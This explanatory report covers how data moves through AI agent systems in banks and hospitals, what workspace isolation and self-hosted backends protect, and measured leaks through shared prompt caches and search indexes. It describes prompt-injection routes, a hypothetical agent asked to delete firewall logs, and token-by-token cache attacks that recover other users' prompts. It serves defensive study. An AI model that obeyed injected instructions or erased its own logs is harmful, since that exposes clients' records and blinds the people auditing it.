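# Workspace isolation and self-hosted backends for AI agents in finance, healthcare and government

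## The parts of an AI agent system and the path its data takes

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run in a loop. The model requests an action, receives the result and requests the next action until the task is complete. Banks, hospitals and public agencies want to use agents on confidential records, and suppliers commonly offer two controls to make this acceptable. Workspace isolation gives each team or client its own workspace, a named division of an account with its own keys, files, sessions, settings and permissions. Self-hosting moves part or all of the agent's backend (its server side, excluding the model) onto infrastructure the organisation controls.

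Official advice is more cautious than the market. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Investigating money laundering and handling patient files don't meet either condition. How far workspace isolation and self-hosted backends can close the gap between this advice and such uses depends on which part of the system holds the data and which organisation runs that part.

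### A bank's payments agent and its parts

A bank might use an agent to investigate suspicious payments, with a separate workspace for each corporate client. In each workspace, the agent has one tool for querying the transaction database, one for writing case notes, and one for emailing people outside the bank, for instance to ask a client what a transfer was for. A human investigator opens each case and decides its outcome.

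Real products come close to this. In May 2026, FIS, a large supplier of banking software, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent built with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (FIS, 2026). When a case opens, the agent is meant to gather evidence from across the bank's core systems, compare the activity with known money-laundering patterns and send the riskiest cases to an investigator, who still makes every decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users.

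Definitions of an AI agent system differ in how many parts they list. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, lists two parts, at least one generative model and the "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. The six cyber agencies list five: the model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Tracing data requires dividing the system differently, because different parties can hold the credentials, histories and logs.

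| Part | What it does | What it holds in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text it receives and returns an answer or a request for an action | The whole case so far, for the length of each request |
| Harness | Runs the loop: calls the model, passes on its tool requests, keeps the session going | A passing copy of everything that goes to and from the model |
| Session history | Records every model call, tool call and result | The full case, transactions included |
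| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | For example, that a client pays its suppliers at the end of each quarter |
| Credential store | Keeps the keys and tokens that open other systems | The key to the outbound email account |
| Sandbox | Provides a restricted environment for the agent's code and commands | Files the agent makes, such as a spreadsheet of transfers |
| Tools | Carry out the actions, often through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources | Transactions, case notes and sent mail, each in its own system |
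| Logs | Give auditors and engineers a record of events | Who opened the case, which query ran and when |

The session history is the fullest of these records. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes it as an append-only log, which the software adds to but does not rewrite. The log lets an interrupted investigation resume, but it also amounts to a second copy of the client's transactions outside the bank's secured database. Memory lasts even longer. Anthropic offers a scheduled process called "dreaming" that goes through past sessions and memory stores and extracts patterns for later use. If two clients' cases shared a memory store, a fact from one could turn up in the other.

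Logs need separate treatment because a session history is not necessarily good evidence of what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the agent system's monitoring, so the harness may record a request for a query while only the database's log shows what ran. They also advise operators to deny agents write access to logs. In their hypothetical example, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent's permissions allow both.

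### The split between harness and sandbox

Anthropic's first design for its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, put the session history, the harness and the sandbox in a single container, an enclosed environment on a server. Anthropic's April 2026 engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the reasons for separating them. Some had little to do with security. When a container failed, its session was lost, and every session had to wait for a container to start even if it never used one. To debug a stuck session, an engineer would have had to open a command line inside a container that often held user data, so in effect engineers could not debug these sessions.

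The old design was insecure because it ran code written by the model in the same environment as the agent's credentials. A prompt injection is text that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In this design, an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the access tokens stored there could open new, unrestricted sessions.

In the new design, the harness sits outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. The session history is stored outside both, so a new harness can read it after a crash and continue from the last event. Tokens for MCP tools stay in a vault. A proxy, or go-between server, fetches the right token and makes the outside call, so neither the harness nor the container handles the token. This creates a trust boundary between the harness and the container,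 meaning that one side does not rely on the other to behave well.

The split also lets the two sides run in different places. Previously, customers who wanted an agent to work inside their private cloud network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes much the same division. OpenAI runs the harness, the agent's commands run in an "environment" that either OpenAI or the customer provides, and the customer's application server submits tasks and receives the results. An agent that only calls outside services doesn't need an environment.

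What the split protects is the credentials. The records themselves still pass through the harness and the model.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the bank rents a hosted service. The supplier runs the model, the harness and the session database. The transaction database and the small program that queries it stay at the bank. A readable copy is one its holder can see in plain text. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but the party at each end decrypts what it receives.

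1. An investigator asks whether a transfer of €480,000 to a new supplier fits the client's usual pattern. The bank's application passes the question to the harness, which adds it to the session history. The bank and the agent supplier can now both read it.

2. The harness sends the model the question along with the standing instructions, the definitions of the tools and the conversation so far, which is the bundle that Anthropic documents for its own agent software. Whoever runs the model holds a readable copy at least while the model computes its reply. What that company keeps afterwards is a matter of contract.

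3. The model returns a structured request, consisting of the name of a tool and its arguments: here an account number and a range of dates. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own; other software has to carry out the request. The supplier already holds something sensitive at this point, namely which account is under investigation.

4. The bank's program logs in to the database and runs the query, which produces 200 rows. For the moment only the bank can read them, and the database password never leaves the bank. The email key is a different matter if it sits in the supplier's credential store, since the supplier then has custody of the secret even though the model never receives it.

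5. The program posts the rows back to the harness, which writes them into the session history. The supplier now holds a stored, readable copy of the client's transactions.

6. The harness sends the model a new request with the original messages, the model's earlier response and the 200 rows. The company that runs the model holds them in plain text for as long as the computation lasts, or longer if its terms allow. The model then either answers or requests another tool, and the loop goes back to step 3. Its output joins the session history too.

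Here one supplier provides both the harness and the model. If they come from different companies, each company gets a readable copy of the data. In a case with twenty tool calls in sequence, the rows from the first call are sent to the model twenty times, unless the harness trims or summarises the conversation. Trimming shortens what the model receives but deletes nothing from the log. In Anthropic's design, the session history keeps the full record so that the harness can go back to it.

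With Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the bank can run the sandbox on its own machines, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic because the model needs the results to continue. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes the same division for programming work. Code repositories, secrets and files stay on the customer's infrastructure, while prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript.

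Storage also affects which contracts a customer can get. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a model provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after replying, subject to stated exceptions. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says ZDR is not available for the hosted service, because Anthropic's servers keep conversation history, sandbox state and outputs until the customer deletes them. The exception is a version in which the customer runs the whole service and stores that data itself. OpenAI does not offer ZDR for its Agents API either, even with a self-hosted sandbox.

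### Why an agent exposes more than a chatbot

A simple chatbot exposes what a person types into it. The person chooses which text to paste, reads the reply and carries out any next steps by hand. Anthropic's developer API worked this way when it opened in 2023, returning one reply to each request.

The payments agent takes over each of those steps. It selects the rows to fetch, so a vague question can pull in far more data than an investigator would have pasted. Its credentials give it access to a database and a mailbox, so it can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. Every result also goes back to the model as text, and some of that text is written by strangers. For example, the reference line on a payment contains whatever the payer typed, which could be an instruction to the agent.

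The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that, in the worst case, an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to the agent's tools. In the bank example, the attacker could obtain one client's transaction records and mail them out. The six agencies add that agent systems are an attractive target because they pool prompts, organisational data and secret keys in one place. In another hypothetical, they describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

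NIST made the same distinction when it asked industry for evidence on agent security. It requested information on systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system itself, and excluded ordinary chatbots. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in its reply, *Agent Security RFI*, that the difference is trust. Conventional software follows instructions written in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own actions, so an organisation has to trust the system's judgment as well as its execution. That seems right, and it is why access rules designed for predictable programs apply only partly to agents.

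### Four demands, and what counts as a guarantee

Regulated organisations need four things from an AI agent system, however the particular law words them. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to a record can read it, which excludes the supplier's staff unless the organisation grants them that right. Separation means that one client's or patient's data stays out of another's case, since two of the bank's corporate clients may well be competitors. Proof of what was done means a record of what the agent read, what it did and who approved it, which a supervisor or court can check years later. Control over suppliers means that the organisation knows which companies handle its data, can set terms for them, and can leave them.

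FIS addresses most of this list in its announcement. It promises that client data will remain within FIS-controlled infrastructure at all times, that every conclusion will be traceable, and that banks already on its systems will avoid "outside vendor exposure". It does not mention separation between a bank's own clients or say where the Claude models will run. The location matters because the model has to receive the evidence in plain text (step 6), so the first promise can be literally true only if the model also runs on infrastructure that FIS controls.

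A guarantee is a property that holds against a named adversary under stated assumptions. Credential handling is one example. In Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the sandbox holds only a placeholder for a secret key, and a proxy swaps in the real key as the request leaves for the outside service. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in the sandboxes it hosts. The guaranteed property is that code in the sandbox cannot read the stored key. The adversary is anyone who gains control of that code, for example through prompt injection. The assumptions are that the vault and the proxy work correctly and that no other copy of the key is within reach. The guarantee does not cover anything derived from the stored key. Anthropic warns that if the outside service responds with a new session token, that token reaches the sandbox unprotected.

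Other measures only make harm less likely or less severe. Anthropic's engineers considered leaving tokens where the model could reach them but limiting what each token permits. They objected that this relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. The objection is fair, but a narrow token does set a hard limit if the service behind it enforces the scope. It remains uncertain how much damage is possible within that limit.

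The NCSC makes a similar contrast between prompt injection and SQL injection, an old attack that smuggles commands into a database query. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. The Record reported that the agency sees a good chance that no such remedy will ever exist for prompt injection, because instructions and data reach a language model as one stream of text. Filters help, but they miss some malicious messages. If a filter stops 99 per cent of them and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends 100 gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

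How well a safeguard works depends as much on who the attacker is as on how strong the mechanism is. Keeping a key out of the sandbox can stop an outsider who has hijacked the agent, but not an administrator at the supplier who can open the vault that holds the key.

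## What workspace isolation separates

Two of the bank's corporate clients, A and B, each have their own workspace. The strictest standard for isolating them is noninterference, defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). By this standard, nothing anyone does in workspace A affects what anyone can see in workspace B. Suppliers promise much less than this, and they use the word "workspace" in at least four ways.

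### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a machine with users, commands and states. Each command moves the machine to a new state, and a fixed function determines what each user sees in each state. A history w lists the commands so far and who gave them. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after w, and purge(w, G) for the same history with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

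view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w, G))

for every possible history w and every user u in G′.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents the definition as an experiment in which a user gives a command, looks at the result and tries to tell the real history from the purged one. For the bank, this means removing from Monday's log everything that A's investigators and their agents did, then running the day again. If B's investigator would see a different search result, error message or usage limit, then A has interfered with B. Isolation also requires that B not interfere with A. Military systems often need protection in only one direction, so that unclassified users see no trace of top-secret work, but rival clients need it in both.

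Most security products, including workspaces, rely on access control, or rules about who may open what. Rushby objects that a system can follow such rules exactly and still be obviously insecure. Suppose nobody in B may open A's files, but the system returns "access denied" for a file that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't. B's users can then learn whether A has a file called "merger" by requesting it. Noninterference would require the same response in both cases.

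The standard is hard to meet and even harder to verify. It covers every possible history, so testing can't prove that a system passes, only reveal failures. Rushby proves a version of an earlier theorem that reduces the claim to checks on single steps, chiefly that no command in A may change the part of the state that B can see. The definition assumes that the system knows who its users are, and it does not cover what people can work out from information they are allowed to have. It also counts only the outputs in the model, so the bank has to include response times there if it cares about them. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the comparison for an agent has to be between the probabilities of what B might see.

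### Four things called a workspace

In the first sense, a workspace is a division of a model provider's account. Anthropic (2024) introduced workspaces as a way to organise resources, manage access and cap spending across several deployments, such as a test version and a live one. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon claims anything like noninterference for its workspaces.

According to AWS's *Projects and workspaces on the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, a workspace is the same resource as a project in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models. Customers use it to separate applications, environments or experiments. OpenAI uses "workspace" to mean a customer's whole tenancy in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens*, the customer's administrator decides whether the workspace's users may create access tokens for its agents. An OpenAI workspace separates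 the bank from OpenAI's other customers, but it does not separate clients A and B within the bank.

On a developer's machine, a workspace is usually just a folder. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that the folder is only the default working directory, "not a hard sandbox". The agent's file tools can use full paths to reach other parts of the machine unless the user turns sandboxing on. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several coding agents, usually gives each agent its own git worktree, a separate working copy of a code repository. Bernstein's *Enterprise evaluation guide* says worktrees "are not a security sandbox", because an agent can still run any code with the privileges of the program that started it. A worktree stops agents from overwriting each other's files but does little to protect confidentiality.

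Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, uses "workspace" in almost the opposite sense. According to Docker's *Workspace trust*, the workspace is the folder that a sandboxed agent can fully access, and by default the agent's changes appear immediately on the user's own machine. The workspace in this sense is shared with the agent, not isolated from it. A bank that finds "workspace isolation" in a sales document should ask which of these things it would be buying.

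### What a provider's workspace covers

The kind of isolation relevant to the payments agent is the division of a provider's account into workspaces. Anthropic's *Workspaces* gives the general rule that every request runs in exactly one workspace and can reach only the resources there. The *Workspaces* reference for programmers also describes settings for data storage and for review by Anthropic's staff. The prompt cache, also listed in the table below, stores the processed opening of a prompt so that a later request with an identical opening costs less and starts sooner.

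| | Tied to the workspace | Shared across the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | Keys made for one workspace | Keys that name a workspace on each request |
| Stored work | Files, batches of requests, skills, agent sessions, stored credentials | |
| Prompt caches | On Anthropic's own API and some clouds | On other clouds |
| People | Members and their roles | Administrators and billing staff, who belong to every workspace |
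| Limits | Spending and rate caps | The organisation's overall caps |
| Review by Anthropic's staff | On or off | |
| Billing | Usage reports | The bill |
| Model and hardware | | Both |

Bedrock's list is shorter, with access policies, cost tracking and usage metrics for each project. AWS calls this "application-level isolation" and says it spares customers from creating separate AWS accounts.

Some of the shared items can break noninterference. Anthropic limits an organisation to ten active tunnels to MCP servers across all its workspaces. If A's team has opened all ten, B's team learns something about A when it tries to open another and fails. Rate limits can have the same effect when heavy work in A uses up the organisation's allowance. Neither leak reveals much, and the bank can prevent the second by setting workspace limits that add up to no more than the organisation's limit.

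Whether workspaces have separate prompt caches depends on the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, each workspace has its own cache on Anthropic's API, on Claude Platform on AWS and on Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed version, all of an organisation's workspaces share one. A cache hit never changes the model's answer, but it makes the reply start sooner. Where the cache is shared, B could in principle send an exact guess at the opening of A's prompt and tell from the delay whether anyone had sent it before. The difference between clouds is easy to overlook because the code looks much the same on Claude Platform on AWS and on Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, a program names its workspace in a line of the request called anthropic-workspace-id, according to AWS's *Workspaces*, and Bedrock accepts a line with the same name.

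Permissions have gaps too. Holders of Anthropic's Workspace Limited Developer role cannot open agent sessions or memory stores on Anthropic's website, but they can create API keys, and Anthropic notes that the limits do not apply to the API. An employee whom the bank has barred from reading A's case in a browser could therefore read it with a few lines of code. Older workspace keys also keep working after the employee who created them has left.

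There is little separation inside a workspace. Anthropic warns that stored credentials belong to the workspace, so anyone with an API key for it can use them. If clients A and B shared a workspace, a program working on A's case could open B's connected services. Each client therefore needs its own workspace. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation by default, and AWS allows 1,000 Bedrock projects per account. A bank with several thousand corporate clients would have to negotiate a higher limit, spread its clients over several accounts or build some of the separation itself.

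A workspace can also restrict the supplier's access to data. Anthropic's staff may look at data from a workspace only when its review setting is on. A bank that keeps the retained data in its own external storage must turn review off, since Anthropic doesn't offer to review data held there.

### How strongly a system enforces the line

A workspace is a label, so some other mechanism has to enforce the isolation. The methods below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and a single error can defeat any of them.

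| Method | How it keeps A's records from B | One error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in application code | The program adds a condition such as "client = B" to each query | A programmer leaves the condition out of one query |
| Row rules in the database | The database adds the condition itself, based on who is connected | The program connects as a user exempt from the rules, or a reused connection keeps the last client's identity |
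| Separate encryption keys | Nobody can read A's stored records without A's key | One service has permission to use every client's key |
| Separate machines | A's and B's programs and data run on different servers | The same password or network route works on both |
| Separate accounts | Each client has its own administrators, credentials and resources | One administrator or automated process has rights in both |

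The ranking reflects how unusual an error has to be to break the isolation. Programmers write new queries every week, and any of them can lack a filter. An administrator gets rights across accounts only if someone grants them, though people do this for convenience and then forget about it.

The order also depends on the threat. Separate keys protect A's records well against someone who steals a backup, but not against a bug in a program that has already decrypted them. The database's row rules may be the better defence against such a bug. An agent's harness is often exposed to this second threat, because one harness may serve every client and have permission to decrypt all their records.

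AWS describes the isolation between Bedrock projects as "application-level", which suggests that they belong near the top of the table. Anthropic describes what a workspace key can access but not the mechanism that enforces the limit, so a customer cannot confidently place workspaces in the table. An instruction in the agent's prompt to look only at B's records does not belong in the table, because no mechanism enforces it. If the agent has a tool that can run any query, a prompt injection can override the instruction.

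### Search that respects permissions

An agent often finds records by searching for text that resembles its question, a technique called retrieval. The system ranks stored passages by relevance and puts the best ones into the model's prompt. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that relevance has nothing to do with permission. If A and B have similar loan agreements in one index, the best match for a question about B's loan may well be A's. Secure retrieval has to return only documents that meet two conditions:

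{ d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here q is the question, d a document, θ a minimum relevance, u the user and P the access policy. Both conditions must hold, but the order in which a system applies them makes a large difference.

Suppose an index holds 900 documents from client A and 100 from client B. An investigator who is allowed to see only B's documents runs a search that returns the top ten. For simplicity, assume that relevance is unrelated to ownership.

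| | A's documents shown, on average | B's documents shown, on average | Chance of seeing none of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 | 1 | 35% |
| Filter after ranking | 0 | 1 | 35% |
| Filter before ranking | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Without a filter, the chance that all ten documents belong to B is about one in 15 billion. A filter after ranking removes A's documents from the same ten. The investigator usually gets one or two results, and about a third of the time gets none, even though 100 permitted documents exist. To return ten on average, the system would have to pick 100 documents before filtering. A filter before ranking limits the search to B's 100 documents and returns the best ten. Real results would be less extreme, because a question about B's business is more likely to retrieve B's documents, but the assumption is fairly close for two rivals that borrow on similar terms.

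The example also shows the difference between access control and noninterference. A filter after ranking never shows B one of A's documents, so it passes any test of who may open which documents. But if A's 900 documents were deleted, the investigator would see ten results instead of one. A's files therefore affect what B can observe, which violates noninterference. An investigator who knows that B has 100 documents could guess that someone else's documents are displacing them from the results. Filtering before ranking removes this effect, except that some search engines weight words by how rare they are across the whole index. In those engines, A's documents would still change the order of B's results.

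Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, built their design into an open-source server called OGX. The server labels each document with its owner when it enters the index. At search time, it checks whether the user may search that collection at all, then filters individual passages, within the search itself where the database allows it. All tenants share one model. Arceo and Narsing assume that this model may leak anything it receives, so the server must enforce access limits before the prompt is assembled. The harness also runs on the server, so a user's program can choose the question but cannot skip the checks.

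They tested it with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) that had 100 documents each. Without the filter, 98 to 100 per cent of 300 attempts to reach another tenant's documents succeeded. With it, none did. The high success rate without the filter is unsurprising, since the attempts asked for other tenants' documents and nothing blocked them. The results for prompt injection are more informative. Without the filter, 72 of 90 malicious prompts retrieved another tenant's data when the harness ran on the user's side, and 56 did when it ran on the server. With the filter, none did in either place, because it selects documents by the user's identity, regardless of the prompt's wording.

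Filtering on the user's side also stopped every attempt, but only because the test program went through the filter. A compromised program could call the unfiltered search instead. Moving the harness to the server prevents this but adds about three seconds per request, while the permission check itself adds about 19 milliseconds.

The order of filtering mattered as much in these tests as in the worked example. With a database that could filter only after ranking, the system still leaked nothing, but recall in the top five results (roughly, the share of relevant passages it found) fell from 1.000 with 100 passages to 0.002 with 50,000, which made the search almost useless. An organisation may then be tempted to loosen the filter, so using a database that filters during the search, as Arceo and Narsing advise, helps security as well as quality.

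The result comes close to a guarantee in the strict sense. The adversary is a malicious tenant, a compromised user program or a faulty tool. The result assumes that the login system matches each person to the right tenant, that nobody changes the ownership labels, that databases apply filters faithfully and that the checks happen before the model sees anything. The tests used a mock login service, so they did not check the first assumption. The design does not cover timing attacks or insiders who run the servers, and it can't remove what the model learned in training.

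### A bank that advises two rivals

Every method so far grants or denies access based on who the user is and what the record is. Some banking work needs a rule that also depends on what the user has already read. An analyst who advises one oil company must not see a competitor's plans, although the analyst could have taken either company as a first client. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal model. At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's rules required such walls, and a bank that could show it had enforced them had a defence against some criminal charges.

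The model arranges records in three levels. Each record belongs to one company's dataset, and each dataset belongs to a conflict-of-interest class that contains companies in competition. The system keeps a table of which user has read which record. A user may read a new record r only if, for every record c that the user has already read,

class(c) ≠ class(r) or company(c) = company(r).

An analyst who has not yet read any files can read any company's. Once she reads a file from Oil Company A, she can no longer read Oil Company B's files, but she can still read a bank's or a carmaker's. If she then reads one bank's file, she loses access to the other banks' files too. Her choices determine which files she is barred from, and those restrictions are mandatory.

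A second rule restricts writing, because information can leak between competitors through a third company's file. Suppose one analyst reads the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another reads those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies a fact about Oil Company A into the bank's file, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore allow a user to write to a company's file only if that user can't read identifiable information about any other company. Taken literally, this means an analyst who has read two companies' files can write to neither. An agent constantly writes to case notes, memory and its session history, so it could hardly function under this rule once it had read two clients' files.

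Fixed workspaces cannot express the policy. If the analyst is a member of both oil companies' workspaces, nothing stops her from reading both. If she is a member of only one, an administrator has already chosen for her. Brewer and Nash showed the same problem in the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military scheme of fixed clearances. In their example, a colleague falls ill and management wants another analyst to take over a client. That is safe only if she has not yet read a rival's file, and her clearance does not record what she has read. A workspace's membership list does not record it either. If an administrator moved the oil analyst from one workspace to the other, the list would show only one membership, but she would still know what she had read in the first.

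Agents make this rule easier to misapply. Brewer and Nash say it must apply to the human user, not to each process the user runs, because otherwise one person could read both rivals' data through two programs. If the system treats each agent session as a new user with no history, an analyst can run sessions in two workspaces and read both reports without either session breaking the rule. Brewer and Nash also prove that covering five competing carmakers takes at least five analysts, and agents don't lower that minimum if a person reads what each agent produces.

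Goguen and Meseguer's framework can describe such a policy because it allows noninterference to depend on what has happened so far. In *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, Ravi Sandhu points out that the policy needs labels that change over time. The bank would need to add a register of which clients compete and a record, across all workspaces, of what each employee has read, directly or through an agent. The system would check that record before opening a session or returning a tool result, and update it in the same operation, so that two simultaneous requests for rival files could not both succeed.

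Workspaces would still be useful in this design. If each agent session can read and write only one client's workspace, it can take notes there without carrying anything to another client, which avoids the most restrictive effects of the write rule. The employee's history then determines which sessions they may open. Administrators of the bank's Anthropic organisation have access to every workspace from the start, so the bank would have to keep them out of client work altogether or give rival clients separate accounts with different administrators.

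## Leaks between workspaces and between customers

Two clients can have separate workspaces and still share a model server, a search index or a connector to an outside service. Researchers have measured leaks through some of these shared parts, and companies have had to report other leaks. Some leaks reveal only that somebody sent a particular text, while others expose another customer's full records.

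### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the server computes numbers called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can store the keys and values for those tokens in a key-value cache and reuse them for the second prompt, but it has to compute new ones from the first token that differs onward.

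A faster reply therefore shows that someone who shares the cache recently sent the same text. If the text is a draft merger agreement for client A, someone who already has a copy can learn that the draft is in use, but not who is using it. Some services, such as Anthropic's, report in each response how many tokens came from the cache, so there is no need to time the replies.

An attacker can confirm a text they already have with a single request, but reading an unknown prompt takes many. The attacker guesses the next token, checks whether the match has grown, and continues from the right guess. This is dangerous because the numbers of guesses needed at each position are added together, not multiplied. With 1,000 plausible tokens at each of 50 positions, there are 1,000⁵⁰ possible prompts, but guessing one position at a time takes at most 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 guesses.

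### What attackers have recovered in tests

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, carried out such a chain against SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. They used the order of the replies to tell which guesses were correct. SGLang's scheduler first serves the waiting requests that have the longest cached opening, so it answers a correct guess before the wrong ones. The attacker ran a second language model to propose likely next tokens. The target was Llama 2 13B on one graphics processor.

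| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 81% |
| The template, but not what the user entered | 99% | 99% |
| The user's entry, but not the template | 98% | 91% |

The middle row is the most worrying for banks and hospitals because they use standard forms. The attack fully recovered 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts when the attacker knew nothing, and 170 when the attacker knew the template. In one health example, it revealed a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

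These rates come from runs with a single simulated user, conditions that favoured the attacker. In a separate test, the attack recovered less text once there were over 200 users, because their requests pushed older entries out of memory. Wu and colleagues did not try the attack on a public cloud, where a guess may reach a different machine from the one that holds the victim's entry.

Some commercial services have also shared caches between customers. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. The study compared 250 response times from the second account with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.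 It found caching at eight providers, and at seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another's. At OpenAI this affected a model that converts text into numbers for search, while the chat model tested shared its cache only within an organisation.

Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct anyone's prompt. Over a real network, they could not reliably detect one extra matching token, and the cache stored each guess, which spoiled repeat measurements.

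Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, got further by using the token counts that services report. On one live service, they recovered eight consecutive words from a prompt they had planted, choosing each word from four known candidates, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 candidates for each word, they estimate that it would take 98,370 requests. They found no live setting in which they could reliably extract arbitrary text. Confirming a known document is therefore a practical attack wherever customers share a cache, but reading a stranger's prompt on a commercial service is still mostly a laboratory result.

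### Where providers now separate caches

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed the model concerned before the study came out. A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. Fireworks had been one of the seven providers with a cache shared by all customers.

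Anthropic already kept organisations separate, and it set 5 February 2026 as the date for also separating workspaces on its own API and on Microsoft's cloud.

| Route to the model | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | Users of one workspace |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version | All workspaces in one organisation |
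| OpenAI's API | Everyone in one organisation |
| A gateway that uses one provider account for everybody | Potentially all of the gateway's customers |

Gu and colleagues consider the risk from organisation-wide caches slight, because an organisation decides who its members are. That is reasonable for most companies, but less so for a bank whose teams work for rival clients within the same organisation. Gu and colleagues suggest separate organisations for groups that must not learn about each other, but according to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI customers cannot create additional organisations themselves.

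The last row of the table covers requests sent through a gateway, a program that passes requests from many users to one or more model providers. If the gateway sends every request under its own key, the provider treats the users as one customer and lets them share a cache. Fahey found that sharing between accounts reappeared at all three providers when requests went through OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway. At Groq, all of the requests that should have missed the cache hit it, compared with 4.8 per cent at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

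Sun and colleagues later found the same effect in all five open-source gateways they tested, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models, whenever two customers shared a provider key. None of the five gave customers separate keys by default. On OpenRouter, they found the effect for 12 of 28 popular models, although tests of another 11 were inconclusive. A bank might well run its own gateway to control spending. That gateway would undo the separation between the caches of the bank's workspaces unless it used a key from a different workspace for each client.

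Providers share caches between users because separate caches are slower and more expensive. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent on a model with 70 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues had expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send long identical openings. That argument is weaker for agents, because a harness sends the same instructions and tool definitions with every request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 such openings from coding agents, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens. These openings are also public, which helps an attacker, who needs a long known opening to start from.

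A cheaper compromise is to share the public instructions and separate everything after them. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests in a cost model, the compromise raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, while complete separation more than doubled it. It requires a customer label that the provider enforces, and none of the providers they measured offered one.

All of these leaks come from caches that work as designed. A faulty cache can do much more harm. In November 2026, Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* reported that a cache bug in Cloudflare's hosted model service had put other customers' data into 155 responses from the model GLM-5.3. The recipients did not have to guess anything. The figure counts responses, so it does not show how many customers had their data exposed.

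### Search indexes and the Burn-After-Use experiment

Arceo and Narsing's tests showed that a shared search index leaks easily without a permission filter. A semantic cache carries a similar risk. It stores past answers and returns one when a new question resembles an old one, so it is in effect a search index over other people's questions. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, reports that researchers have demonstrated attacks on these caches.

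Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, tested a design that shares far less. They simulated a company with three tenants, each with its own model instance and document store. Human resources held salary records, finance held budget plans, and research held notes on its algorithms. In the attacks, one tenant tried to get another's secrets with prompts such as "What is the salary of employees in HR?"

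For an attacking tenant a and a victim v, the leakage rate is the share of prompts whose answer reveals something from v's documents:

leakage(a → v) = revealing answers / prompts sent

The overall score, averaged across the six possible pairs, was zero because no prompt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment covers only leakage through prompts and the meaning of the answers.

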